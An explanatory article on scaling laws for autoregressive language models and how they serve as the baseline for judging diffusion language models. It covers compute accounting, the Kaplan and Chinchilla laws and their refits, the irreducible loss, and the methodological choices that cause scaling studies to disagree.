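# Scaling Laws of Autoregressive Language Models as the Yardstick for Diffusion Language Models

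## Two ways to generate text and how their scaling is measured

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text and can use them to generate text. Almost every language model in wide use is autoregressive, meaning it writes from left to right, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A diffusion language model learns to repair corrupted text. To generate text, it starts from pure corruption and repairs it in a series of steps. It can fill in many tokens in a single step, so it may be faster than an autoregressive model. *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) traces the idea to 2021, when researchers who had seen diffusion succeed with images first tried it on text.

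Whether diffusion language models can replace autoregressive ones depends a good deal on how much computation they need for training. Researchers compare the two using scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, training data or training computation. The laws for autoregressive models came first and serve as the yardstick for diffusion models.

### Tokens, parameters and compute

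A tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary before a network processes it. Common words are usually single tokens, and rarer ones are split into several. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word.

N is the number of parameters, the values inside the network that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens the network processes during training. C is compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication. In scaling laws, FLOPs are a count of operations, whereas hardware makers use the similar abbreviation FLOPS for operations per second.

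Kaplan and colleagues relate the three approximately by C ≈ 6ND. When the network processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more, for a total of 6N FLOPs per token. Training a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or about 33 hours on a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second.

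### Predicting the next token

The probability of a whole text is a product of smaller probabilities. For four tokens:

p(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × p(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃)

The upright bar means "given". This is the autoregressive factorisation, and an autoregressive model is a network that supplies its factors, one for each token. Take the sentence "The cat sat down", with one token per word, and suppose that a model gives it these (invented) probabilities:

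| Token | Tokens before it | Probability | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | none | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| cat | The | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| sat | The cat | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| down | The cat sat | 0.40 | 0.916 |

The four probabilities multiply to 0.001. The last column turns that product into a sum, 6.91 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Dividing by four gives the loss, 1.73 nats per token. A lower loss is better. One badly predicted token can raise the loss substantially, as "cat" does here by accounting for over two fifths of the total.

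Many papers report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. Here it is e^1.73, or about 5.6, so the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 5.6 equally likely tokens. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8 nats.

During training, the network can make all four predictions in one pass because the true text is already there. But generating a thousand tokens takes a thousand passes, since each new token depends on the one before it.

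### Filling in masked tokens

Masked diffusion, the most common kind of diffusion for text, instead trains a network to recover masked tokens. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used it in *Large Language Diffusion Models* to train LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 2.3 trillion tokens. For each training text, the procedure draws a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1 and gives each token probability t of being replaced by a mask symbol. The network then predicts all the masked tokens at once from the unmasked tokens on both sides.

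Suppose that t comes out at 0.5 and the sentence becomes "The ___ sat ___". The network gives "cat" a probability of 0.10, better than the autoregressive model's 0.05 because "sat" is there to help, and "down" a probability of 0.25, worse than 0.40 because "cat" is missing. The loss counts only the masked tokens: −ln 0.10 − ln 0.25 = 3.69 nats. Since about half the tokens were open to prediction, the formula divides by t to scale the figure up to the full sentence, which gives 7.38 nats, or 1.84 per token:

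loss for one draw = (1/t) × the sum of −ln p(token | visible tokens) over the masked positions

A single draw gives little information, so training averages over very many. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024) reduces the diffusion objective to this kind of weighted average of fill-in-the-blank losses. The average is a likelihood bound, meaning it is never smaller than the model's true negative log-likelihood.

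To generate text, the model starts with only masks. With four masks and two steps, for example, the network first predicts all four tokens. The sampler keeps two, say "The" and "sat", and masks the other two again. In a second pass, the network fills in "cat" and "down". LLaDA can either randomly choose which predictions to mask again or choose those to which the network gave the lowest probability.

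The sampler that Sahoo and colleagues describe saves time by drawing several tokens in one step, but it draws each independently of the others. "The cat sat purring" and "The judge sat presiding" are both reasonable ways to complete "The ___ sat ___", but independent draws can also produce "The judge sat purring". More steps make such mismatches rarer but take more time, so the number of steps controls the trade-off between speed and quality.

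Three methods related to masked diffusion recur in the scaling literature. One is uniform diffusion, which replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary, so the network has to work out which tokens are wrong as well as what should replace them. But it can revise a token several times, whereas standard masked diffusion doesn't change a token after unmasking it.

Continuous diffusion turns each token into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and adds Gaussian noise to it, much as image generators add noise to pixels. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents RePlaid, a model of this type. Its network takes the noisy vectors and outputs a probability for every vocabulary token at every position.

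Block diffusion, as proposed by Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) in *Block Diffusion*, splits the text into blocks of b tokens, generates the blocks from left to right and runs diffusion inside each one. When b = 1 it amounts to autoregression, and when one block covers the whole text it is ordinary masked diffusion.

One reason to expect masked diffusion to learn more slowly than autoregression is that it has more to learn. For the four-token sentence, an autoregressive model has to learn four predictions. A masked model has to predict any token from any subset of the other three, which makes 4 × 2³ = 32 predictions, including the four left-to-right ones. In *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the difference in loss to this, and consider uniform diffusion harder still.

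Masked diffusion also gets less training signal from each pass, because on average only half the tokens are masked and count towards the loss. Arriola and colleagues isolated this effect by training a block diffusion model with block size b = 1, whose objective equals the autoregressive one in expectation. On One Billion Words, a standard test set, it reached a perplexity of 25.56, compared with 22.88 for the autoregressive model. When they masked every token during training, the difference disappeared.

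### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

How much such handicaps matter at large scale is a question for scaling laws. Most of these are power laws, which for compute have the form

L = a × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, a is a constant and α is the exponent. Taking logarithms gives log L = log a − α log C. On axes where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, that is a straight line with slope −α.

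Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.050 for autoregressive models that made the best use of their compute, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A model family with a loss of 3.00 nats would reach 2.67 with ten times the compute and 2.38 with a hundred times. Its perplexity would fall from 20 to 14.5 and then to 10.8. Halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times the compute.

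The line cannot go down forever, because no model can predict text perfectly. Many fits therefore add an irreducible loss E and write L = E + a × C^(−α). The part of the loss above E then follows the straight line.

These formulas are useful because large training runs are too expensive for trial and error. A laboratory can train a series of small models, fit a line to their losses and extend it to estimate the loss of a much larger run. Von Rütte and colleagues tested this on uniform diffusion by training a 10-billion-parameter model with 10²² FLOPs, and its loss closely followed the trend from their smaller runs.

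Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, made a similar check on both kinds of model. They fitted lines to results from budgets up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, then trained models at three times that budget. The losses of the autoregressive and block diffusion models were all about 1.1 per cent above the lines, so the forecasts were slightly too low. The forecast of the gap between the two kinds was closer. At b = 16, the gap was 0.262 nats, against a forecast of 0.257.

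A rival to autoregression can do well in such a comparison because its line lies lower or because it falls faster. If both lines have an exponent of 0.05 and the rival's loss is 10 per cent higher at every budget, the rival needs 1.1²⁰, or 6.7, times the compute to reach the same loss. This ratio, the compute multiple, is the same at every scale. If the rival's exponent is instead 0.06, autoregression's stays at 0.05, and the rival's loss is 10 per cent higher at 10²⁰ FLOPs, the lines cross after compute has grown by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or roughly 14,000. Beyond about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, the rival reaches a lower loss with the same compute.

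Steeper lines do occur, though apparently not often. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes tokens strictly in sequence. After an adjustment for the floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a loss of 3.4 and 29 times to reach 2.5. Later refinements to the transformer moved the line without noticeably changing its slope. The models were tiny, with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the result is a precedent for a change of slope but not much of a guide to the size of that change at modern scale.

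In 2023, Gulrajani and Hashimoto found that a continuous diffusion model was 64 times less efficient to train than an autoregressive one. Research on text diffusion soon turned almost entirely to masked and other discrete methods. Dieleman suspects that the figure contributed to this shift, though he calls that explanation highly speculative.

### What has to be equal

Because these lines are so flat, a small error in the loss produces a large error in the compute multiple. At an exponent of 0.05, a 1 per cent error in the loss becomes a 22 per cent error in the compute multiple, so small differences in how two teams measure loss can be mistaken for differences between methods.

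The choice of tokenizer alone can change a model's loss per token and perplexity. Suppose another tokenizer splits "The cat sat down" into five tokens instead of four, and its model gives the sentence the same total probability of 0.001. The loss is then 1.38 nats per token instead of 1.73, and the perplexity is 4.0 instead of 5.6, even though the model predicts the sentence no better. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this by multiplying the number of tokens by the logarithm of the perplexity, which gives the total loss, and then dividing by a token count common to both models.

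Comparisons are simpler when the training setup is held fixed from the start. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) trained autoregressive, masked, uniform and hybrid models on the same dataset with the same tokenizer, text length and compute budgets, and used the autoregressive scaling line as the reference. They also kept the noise-level component in the autoregressive network, which doesn't need it, so that the parameter counts would match.

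Other conditions are harder to equalise. An autoregressive loss is exact, while a diffusion loss is usually a bound. Sahoo and colleagues warn that different kinds of diffusion have different bounds, so perplexities are not comparable even between those kinds. FLOP counts can also mislead. Wang and colleagues reject the 6N rule for such comparisons because it omits part of the network's computation, and that part is larger in some designs than in others.

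According to *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), autoregressive models perform better when compute is scarce, while masked diffusion does better when data is scarce and training has to repeat the same text many times.

A given compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. The autoregressive line is a fair standard only if each point on it uses the best split between model size and amount of text. Otherwise, any competing model would look better than it should.

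## The autoregressive scaling laws and the balance of parameters and data

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of autoregressive language models falls as a power law in parameters, data and compute, and they advised using most of any extra compute to train larger models. In 2022 a team at DeepMind repeated the study with larger models and concluded that parameters and data should grow together, and this became the standard advice.

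### Three power laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. Their parameter count, N, excluded token embeddings because the trends were cleaner without them. At a fixed N, changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly, so a single number can stand for a model's size.

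For each law, they isolated one quantity by making the others plentiful. For N, they trained models of many sizes on the full dataset until further training hardly helped. For D, they trained one large model on subsets of the data and stopped each run when its loss on held-out text stopped falling. For C, they looked for the lowest loss a model of any size could reach with a given compute budget, and corrected for inefficient batch sizes (a batch is the text a network processes between two updates of its parameters).

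| What is scarce | Law | Effect of doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | loss × 0.95 |
| Data | L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | loss × 0.94 |
| Compute | L = (2.7 × 10²⁸ / C)^0.050 | loss × 0.97 |

The large constants depend on the tokenizer and have no deeper meaning. Compute has the smallest exponent because additional compute has to cover increases in both parameters and data.

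The best model size for a compute budget C grew roughly as C^0.73, and D as C^0.27. The paper concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." Larger models learned more from each token, so reaching a given loss with the least compute meant training a very large model and stopping early, at about 10 per cent above the loss it would eventually have reached. Compared with training a smaller model to within 2 per cent of its final loss, this took 2.7 times the parameters but 65 per cent less compute.

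### Three ways to find the best size

Developers followed this advice and spent their compute mainly on larger models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, yet all three trained on about 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) asked whether this was the right use of the compute. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They also changed the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the updates as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for every model, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues matched it to the length of each run.

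They estimated the best split between parameters and data in three ways. In one, they fixed a set of model sizes and varied the length of training. They ran each size, up to 10 billion parameters, four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest. Each run gave a curve of loss against the compute used so far. At 1,500 points along the compute axis, they recorded the size of the model with the lowest loss and the number of tokens it had been trained on, then fitted power laws to these values.

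Another approach was the IsoFLOP sweep, which fixes the compute instead. The team chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs and trained a range of model sizes on each, with larger models getting fewer tokens. At each budget, the final loss forms a U-shaped curve when plotted against model size, because the smallest models can't use their data well and the largest have seen too little of it. The team fitted a parabola to each curve to find the best size for that budget, then fitted a power law to the nine minima to find how the best size changes with compute. Many later scaling studies use this method because it shows the optimum directly and needs no formula for the loss.

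The remaining method does use a formula, which the team fitted to the final losses of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the penalty for using a finite network, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on finite data. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

| Method | N grows as | D grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sizes | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
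| IsoFLOP sweep | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

IsoFLOP sweeps on two other datasets gave similar results, with N growing as C^0.50 on web pages and as C^0.53 on code.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the procedure originally used to fit the formula's constants had stopped too early. Their corrected constants (E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35, β = 0.37) make the formula agree with the other two methods. The calculations below use these constants before rounding.

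### Deriving the best split

Suppose that the budget is 10²¹ FLOPs. Under C = 6ND, choosing N also fixes D, and the formula shows what each choice costs:

| N | D | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 167 billion | 0.357 | 0.164 | 2.338 |
| 3 billion | 56 billion | 0.244 | 0.245 | 2.306 |
| 10 billion | 17 billion | 0.160 | 0.380 | 2.358 |

To find the bottom of the valley exactly, replace D in the formula with C/(6N):

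L(N) = E + A × N^(−α) + B × (6N/C)^β

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero and multiplying through by N gives

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Making the model 1 per cent larger lowers the size penalty by α per cent, but the model must then train on 1 per cent less data, which raises the data penalty by β per cent. At the best split, these two changes cancel. Since α and β are nearly equal, the two penalties should be nearly equal too, as they are in the middle row of the table.

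Solving for N and D gives the closed form in Hoffmann and colleagues:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α equals β, both powers are one half, and parameters and data grow in step. If β is the smaller, as in the published fit, data should grow faster. Putting the best N and D back into the formula gives the autoregressive line itself:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

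With the refitted constants, that exponent is 0.18.

Most people use a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. Then C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so for 10²¹ FLOPs, N is √(10²¹/120), or about 2.9 billion, and D is about 58 billion. The refitted formula gives almost the same answer, 2.8 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale.

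Hoffmann and colleagues tested this budget directly. Their fixed-size method gave an optimal size of 2.86 billion parameters and the 2020 law gave 4.68 billion, so they trained models of 2.80 and 4.74 billion. The smaller model reached a lower final loss. The difference is only about 0.009 nats under the refitted formula, equivalent to around 11 per cent of the compute, because loss at a fixed compute budget changes little near the optimal model size.

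The disagreement grows with scale. Tenfold compute multiplies N by 5.4 and D by 1.9 under the 2020 advice, and both by about 3.2 under the 2022 advice. Starting both from the same model at 10²¹ FLOPs:

| Compute | 2020 advice: N | 2020 advice: D | 2022 advice: N | 2022 advice: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.9 billion | 58 billion | 2.9 billion | 58 billion |
| 10²² | 15.5 billion | 108 billion | 9.1 billion | 183 billion |
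| 10²⁴ | 447 billion | 373 billion | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion |

At 10²⁴ FLOPs, a model that follows the 2020 advice is trained on less than one token per parameter. The refitted formula predicts that its loss would be only 0.022 nats above the balanced model's, but a balanced model would reach the same loss with 2.3 times less compute. A diffusion model compared with the unbalanced autoregressive model would therefore look 2.3 times more efficient than it was.

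### Chinchilla against Gopher

The large-scale test used Gopher's compute budget, about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOPs. The three methods gave an optimal model size of between 40 and 70 billion parameters for this budget. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much data.

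Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 parts of the Pile, a large collection of varied text, and a perplexity of 7.16 against Gopher's 7.75 on Wikipedia articles. The team gave these figures less weight because a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen some of the test passages. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 per cent and Gopher 54.4.

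The formula suggests where Gopher lost ground:

| Model | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Gopher's extra 210 billion parameters saved 0.031 nats, while its shortage of text cost 0.057.

The comparison didn't isolate the effect of the new split between parameters and data, because Chinchilla also had a newer optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters), a slightly different tokenizer and more precise storage of its parameters during training. In a trial with 680-million-parameter models, the optimiser and storage changes clearly lowered the loss by themselves, so the new split doesn't explain all of the improvement. The team also couldn't afford test runs at sizes between the small models and these two large ones. Still, Chinchilla did better across a broad range of tests, and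 it costs far less to run.

Even the corrected fit may recommend models that are too large, because the best model size grew a little more slowly at the highest budgets than a power law predicts. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, 20 tokens per parameter minimises training loss for a fixed training budget, but a developer who expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model with more training.

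Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, object that the formula has no theoretical basis and that its data exponent β isn't really constant. When they fitted each model size separately, β ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6. A small neural network trained to predict L from N and D roughly halved the formula's error on runs held out from the fit. But the network's best split of compute was much the same as the formula's, with N growing as C^0.48 and D as C^0.50, so the formula is sound on the balance even though it describes the loss imperfectly.

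### The irreducible loss

After "The cat sat", a writer might continue with "down", "on" or "quietly", so even a predictor that knew exactly how often each one follows would be uncertain about the next. The average of this uncertainty is the entropy of the text. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, express it as

loss = entropy of the text + KL divergence

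The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero only when they match. In a scaling law, E estimates the entropy, and the part that falls with scale estimates the divergence.

Entropy depends only on the text and the tokenizer, so it is the same for an autoregressive model and a diffusion model. A fitted E can also include loss from patterns that a particular kind of network can never learn. Barkeshli and colleagues obtained an E of 2.80 from two-layer transformers with a context of only 100 tokens. This is about one nat above the refitted Chinchilla value, although a different dataset and tokenizer may explain some of the difference.

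Henighan and colleagues found clear floors for images, video and mathematics problems. For images of 8 × 8 pixels, the floor was 3.13 nats per token. For language, even the largest models of 2020 were too far from the floor to give a meaningful estimate of it, so the early language laws left it out.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that their scaling laws would eventually break down, and they estimated where. They recommended increasing data only slowly as compute grew, so beyond a certain budget their compute law predicted a lower loss than their data law allowed. The two laws intersect at a loss of about 1.7 nats and a budget of about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOPs. They put the uncertainty at a factor of ten in either direction, but the budget is close to the one DeepMind used for Gopher and Chinchilla.

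A calculation shows why the missing floor does little harm at small scale and a great deal at large scale. Suppose that the refitted formula is exactly right, and that someone who knows nothing of the floor draws a straight line on logarithmic axes through the losses at 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOPs:

| Compute | Loss with the floor | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.55 | 2.60 |
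| 10²¹ | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| 10²² | 2.14 | 2.05 |
| 10²³ | 2.03 | 1.82 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.96 | 1.61 |

Between the two points, the line's error is at most about 2 per cent, and its exponent is 0.052, almost the same as the 0.050 reported in 2020. Extrapolated to 10²⁴ FLOPs, however, the line predicts a loss of 1.61 nats, well below the floor of 1.82.

The same thing happens with real models. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted curves with and without a floor to the losses of six Pythia models, each trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by a factor of nearly two and made the squared error almost ten times larger.

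The floor is hard to estimate because the models used to fit it have losses far above it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that errors in the floor, the exponent and the multiplying constant are linked, and that uncertainty about the exponent makes forecasts less certain the further they extend. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024), which translates scaling laws from one dataset to another, suggests that when its forecasts fail, poor estimates of the floor may be the cause.

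This affects comparisons with diffusion in two ways. An exponent fitted to the whole loss, such as 0.05, and one fitted to the loss above a floor, such as 0.18, can describe the same models, so exponents from different papers can be compared only if both papers treat the floor the same way. The floor also means that a constant gap in loss corresponds to a larger factor in compute as scale grows. A model trained with 10²¹ FLOPs whose loss is 0.05 nats above the refitted autoregressive line has used 1.7 times the compute that an autoregressive model would need to reach the same loss. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the same gap corresponds to a factor of 5.4.

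### Where the exponents come from

Kaplan and colleagues admitted they had no solid theory for any of their scaling laws. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) provides one for the data law. The theory predicts the law's exponent from two measurements of the text, with no free parameters.

One measurement is how quickly context helps. Let H_n be the uncertainty that remains about the next token when a perfect predictor sees the n tokens before it. "Down" is easier to predict after "The cat sat" than after "sat" alone, so H_n falls as n grows. The theory assumes that it approaches its floor as a power law:

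H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

The other is how quickly the connection between two tokens fades with distance. For every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, the team compared how often they occur n places apart with how often they would do so by chance. The strongest pattern in the resulting table weakens as n^(−β). (This β is unrelated to the one in the loss formula.)

The amount of data enters through sampling error. Frequencies counted in D tokens are accurate to about 1/√D, so a pattern at distance n stands out from the noise only if n^(−β) is larger than that. Solving for n gives the furthest distance from which a model can learn anything useful:

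n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its loss is close to H_n at n = n*. Substituting one power law into the other gives

L − H_∞ ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

More data helps, on this account, mainly by letting the model look further back. The team tested the prediction on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

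| Dataset | γ | β | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.173 to 0.185 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The measured ranges are 95 per cent intervals from the first eight points of each learning curve. For TinyStories, ten times the data should extend the useful distance 3.7-fold and cut the loss above the floor by about a third.

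The theory also predicts that the learning curves for different context lengths n will coincide when the axes are rescaled using γ and β, which is harder to satisfy by chance. The team plotted a curve for each n, and the curves were far apart before rescaling but coincided afterwards. The match was poorer for one model family, whose curves fit better with a smaller β than the one measured from the text.

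This account depends on models quickly learning to use the context within their reach. If they learn slowly, the slower process sets the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues found that learning was fast enough for contexts of up to 12 tokens in TinyStories, but they expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks. The useful distance in their experiments was only a few tens of tokens, and nobody knows whether the account holds for models trained on trillions of tokens. They also seem to have fitted their learning curves without subtracting a floor, a practice Barkeshli and colleagues warn against.

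Power laws in language may not fully explain the scaling laws. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers on random walks, in which each step moves to a randomly chosen neighbour on a random network. These sequences contain no power laws, yet the loss still followed one in both N and D. Other papers do derive scaling laws from power laws in the data. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) treats data as a long list of patterns whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so a few are very common and most are rare. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) uses the same law to explain the effect of model size, which Cagnetta and colleagues leave aside, but only for a toy model that predicts each token from the one before.

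Only part of the derivation by Cagnetta and colleagues carries over to diffusion. The step that uses correlations does, because how often two tokens occur n places apart is a property of the text, and the sampling error in D tokens is the same whatever order a model predicts them in. The step that uses entropy requires a left-to-right model. It builds up the loss by adding one earlier token at a time, and the sum reduces to a single H_n only because every prediction is conditioned on an unbroken run of preceding tokens.

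A masked diffusion model predicts a masked token from visible tokens scattered at random on both sides of it. Its equivalent of H_n would have to describe how uncertainty falls as more of those tokens become visible, and there is no reason to assume that the exponent would again be γ. The assumption of fast learning would also need a new test. The theory therefore gives no exponent for diffusion. Cagnetta and colleagues note that, on simple artificial languages, convolutional networks can learn from data more efficiently than transformers, and they leave open whether another architecture or training method could have a steeper line on real text.

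## Why autoregressive scaling studies disagree with one another

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent near 0.50. Both teams trained transformers to predict the next token of ordinary text, so most of the disagreement probably came from differences in how they ran and measured their experiments. In 2024, two groups traced it to how the teams counted parameters and compute and how they trained their models. These choices still affect the results of new studies, and anyone who compares diffusion with autoregression has to make them too.

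Scaling studies disagree about the exponent a in N ∝ C^a, which describes how the optimal model size N grows with training compute C. Under C = 6ND, the number of training tokens D grows as C^(1−a), so a alone describes how to split a growing compute budget between model size and data.

### Which parameters to count

Two of a transformer's matrices have a row for every token in the vocabulary. The input embedding looks up each token's row to get its vector, which takes almost no computation. The output layer does a full matrix multiplication to turn the network's final vector into a score for every token. Kaplan and colleagues left both matrices out of the parameter count N and the compute C, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them.

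Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, worked out why this matters mainly for small models. If a network keeps the same ratio of width to depth as it grows, its body (everything except the vocabulary matrices) grows with the cube of its width, while the vocabulary matrices grow only in proportion to the width. This gives

total parameters = body + ω × body^(1/3)

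and ω = 47,491 fits the Chinchilla models. Combining this with the refitted Chinchilla loss formula gives the exponent that a researcher would find near each size by counting only the body:

| Body parameters | Vocabulary parameters | Vocabulary share | Apparent size exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.7 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 22 million | 18% | 0.61 |
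| 1 billion | 47 million | 5% | 0.54 |
| 10 billion | 102 million | 1% | 0.52 |

Counting every parameter gives 0.51 in every row. Counting only the body exaggerates how fast the best size grows, because as the body grows 100-fold, from 1 million to 100 million parameters, the whole model grows only 21-fold.

Pearce and Song simulated the 2020 study with 20 model sizes, ranging from 790 body parameters to 1.58 billion, and got an exponent of 0.78. They then trained five real models with between 0.8 million and 4.6 million parameters. Pearce and Song got an exponent of 0.49 from these runs when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they counted only body parameters.

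A current example comes from Saunders, Ren and He (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*. Spiking models are autoregressive models whose neurons pass on only zeros and ones, which can save energy on suitable hardware. The vocabulary matrices held 15 to 67 per cent of the parameters in these models. The team fitted one set of runs under three counting conventions:

| What N includes | Size exponent | Best tokens per parameter, from 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs |
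|---|---|---|
| Body | 0.748 | 25.1 to 4.7 |
| Body and output layer | 0.624 | 9.2 to 4.1 |
| Body, output layer and input embedding | 0.556 | 4.9 to 3.5 |

The rows differ only in the counting method, yet the exponent varies across them by most of the gap between the 2020 and 2022 results. At the smallest budget, the recommended number of tokens per parameter also changes by a factor of five.

### Warm-up, batch size and learning rate

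In larger experiments, counting explains only part of the gap. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, rebuilt the 2020 setup with 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and corrected it one step at a time. Their starting target was 0.88, the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured before they adjusted it to 0.73 to allow for inefficient batch sizes. They used two collections of web text, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2:

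| Setup | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size and learning rate tuned, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

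Leaving out the output layer understated the size of the largest models by about 10 per cent and the smallest by about 90 per cent.

The warm-up is the opening stretch of training, in which the learning rate climbs from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model a warm-up of 3,000 updates, or about 1.57 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 5-million-parameter model would train on only 100 million tokens, so it would finish training early in the warm-up. Small models therefore did best with far more data than they would have needed with a shorter warm-up. This inflated the optimal number of training tokens (D) at low compute budgets, which made D seem to grow slowly with compute and the optimal number of parameters (N) seem to grow quickly. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warm-up tokens equal to N.

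Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed the learning rate decay later in the schedule. The 2020 schedule spread this decay over 131 billion tokens, but none of the best runs in the reconstruction needed more than 10 billion, so their learning rate hardly fell. Yet matching the decay to each run lowered the exponent by only 0.03, and the final setup reached 0.497 with a constant learning rate. In Pearce and Song's tiny models, matched decay and no decay both gave an exponent of 0.49. Decay lowers the loss but has little effect on the best split between parameters and data.

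The last correction concerned batch size. At 524,288 tokens per update, the best runs for small models lasted only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues searched for good batch sizes and learning rates on small models, fitted power laws to the results and used these to choose settings for larger models. They also had to make the optimiser average over more past updates, because small batches give noisier gradients. With these settings, the predicted best model size for Chinchilla's compute budget was within 15 per cent of Chinchilla's actual size.

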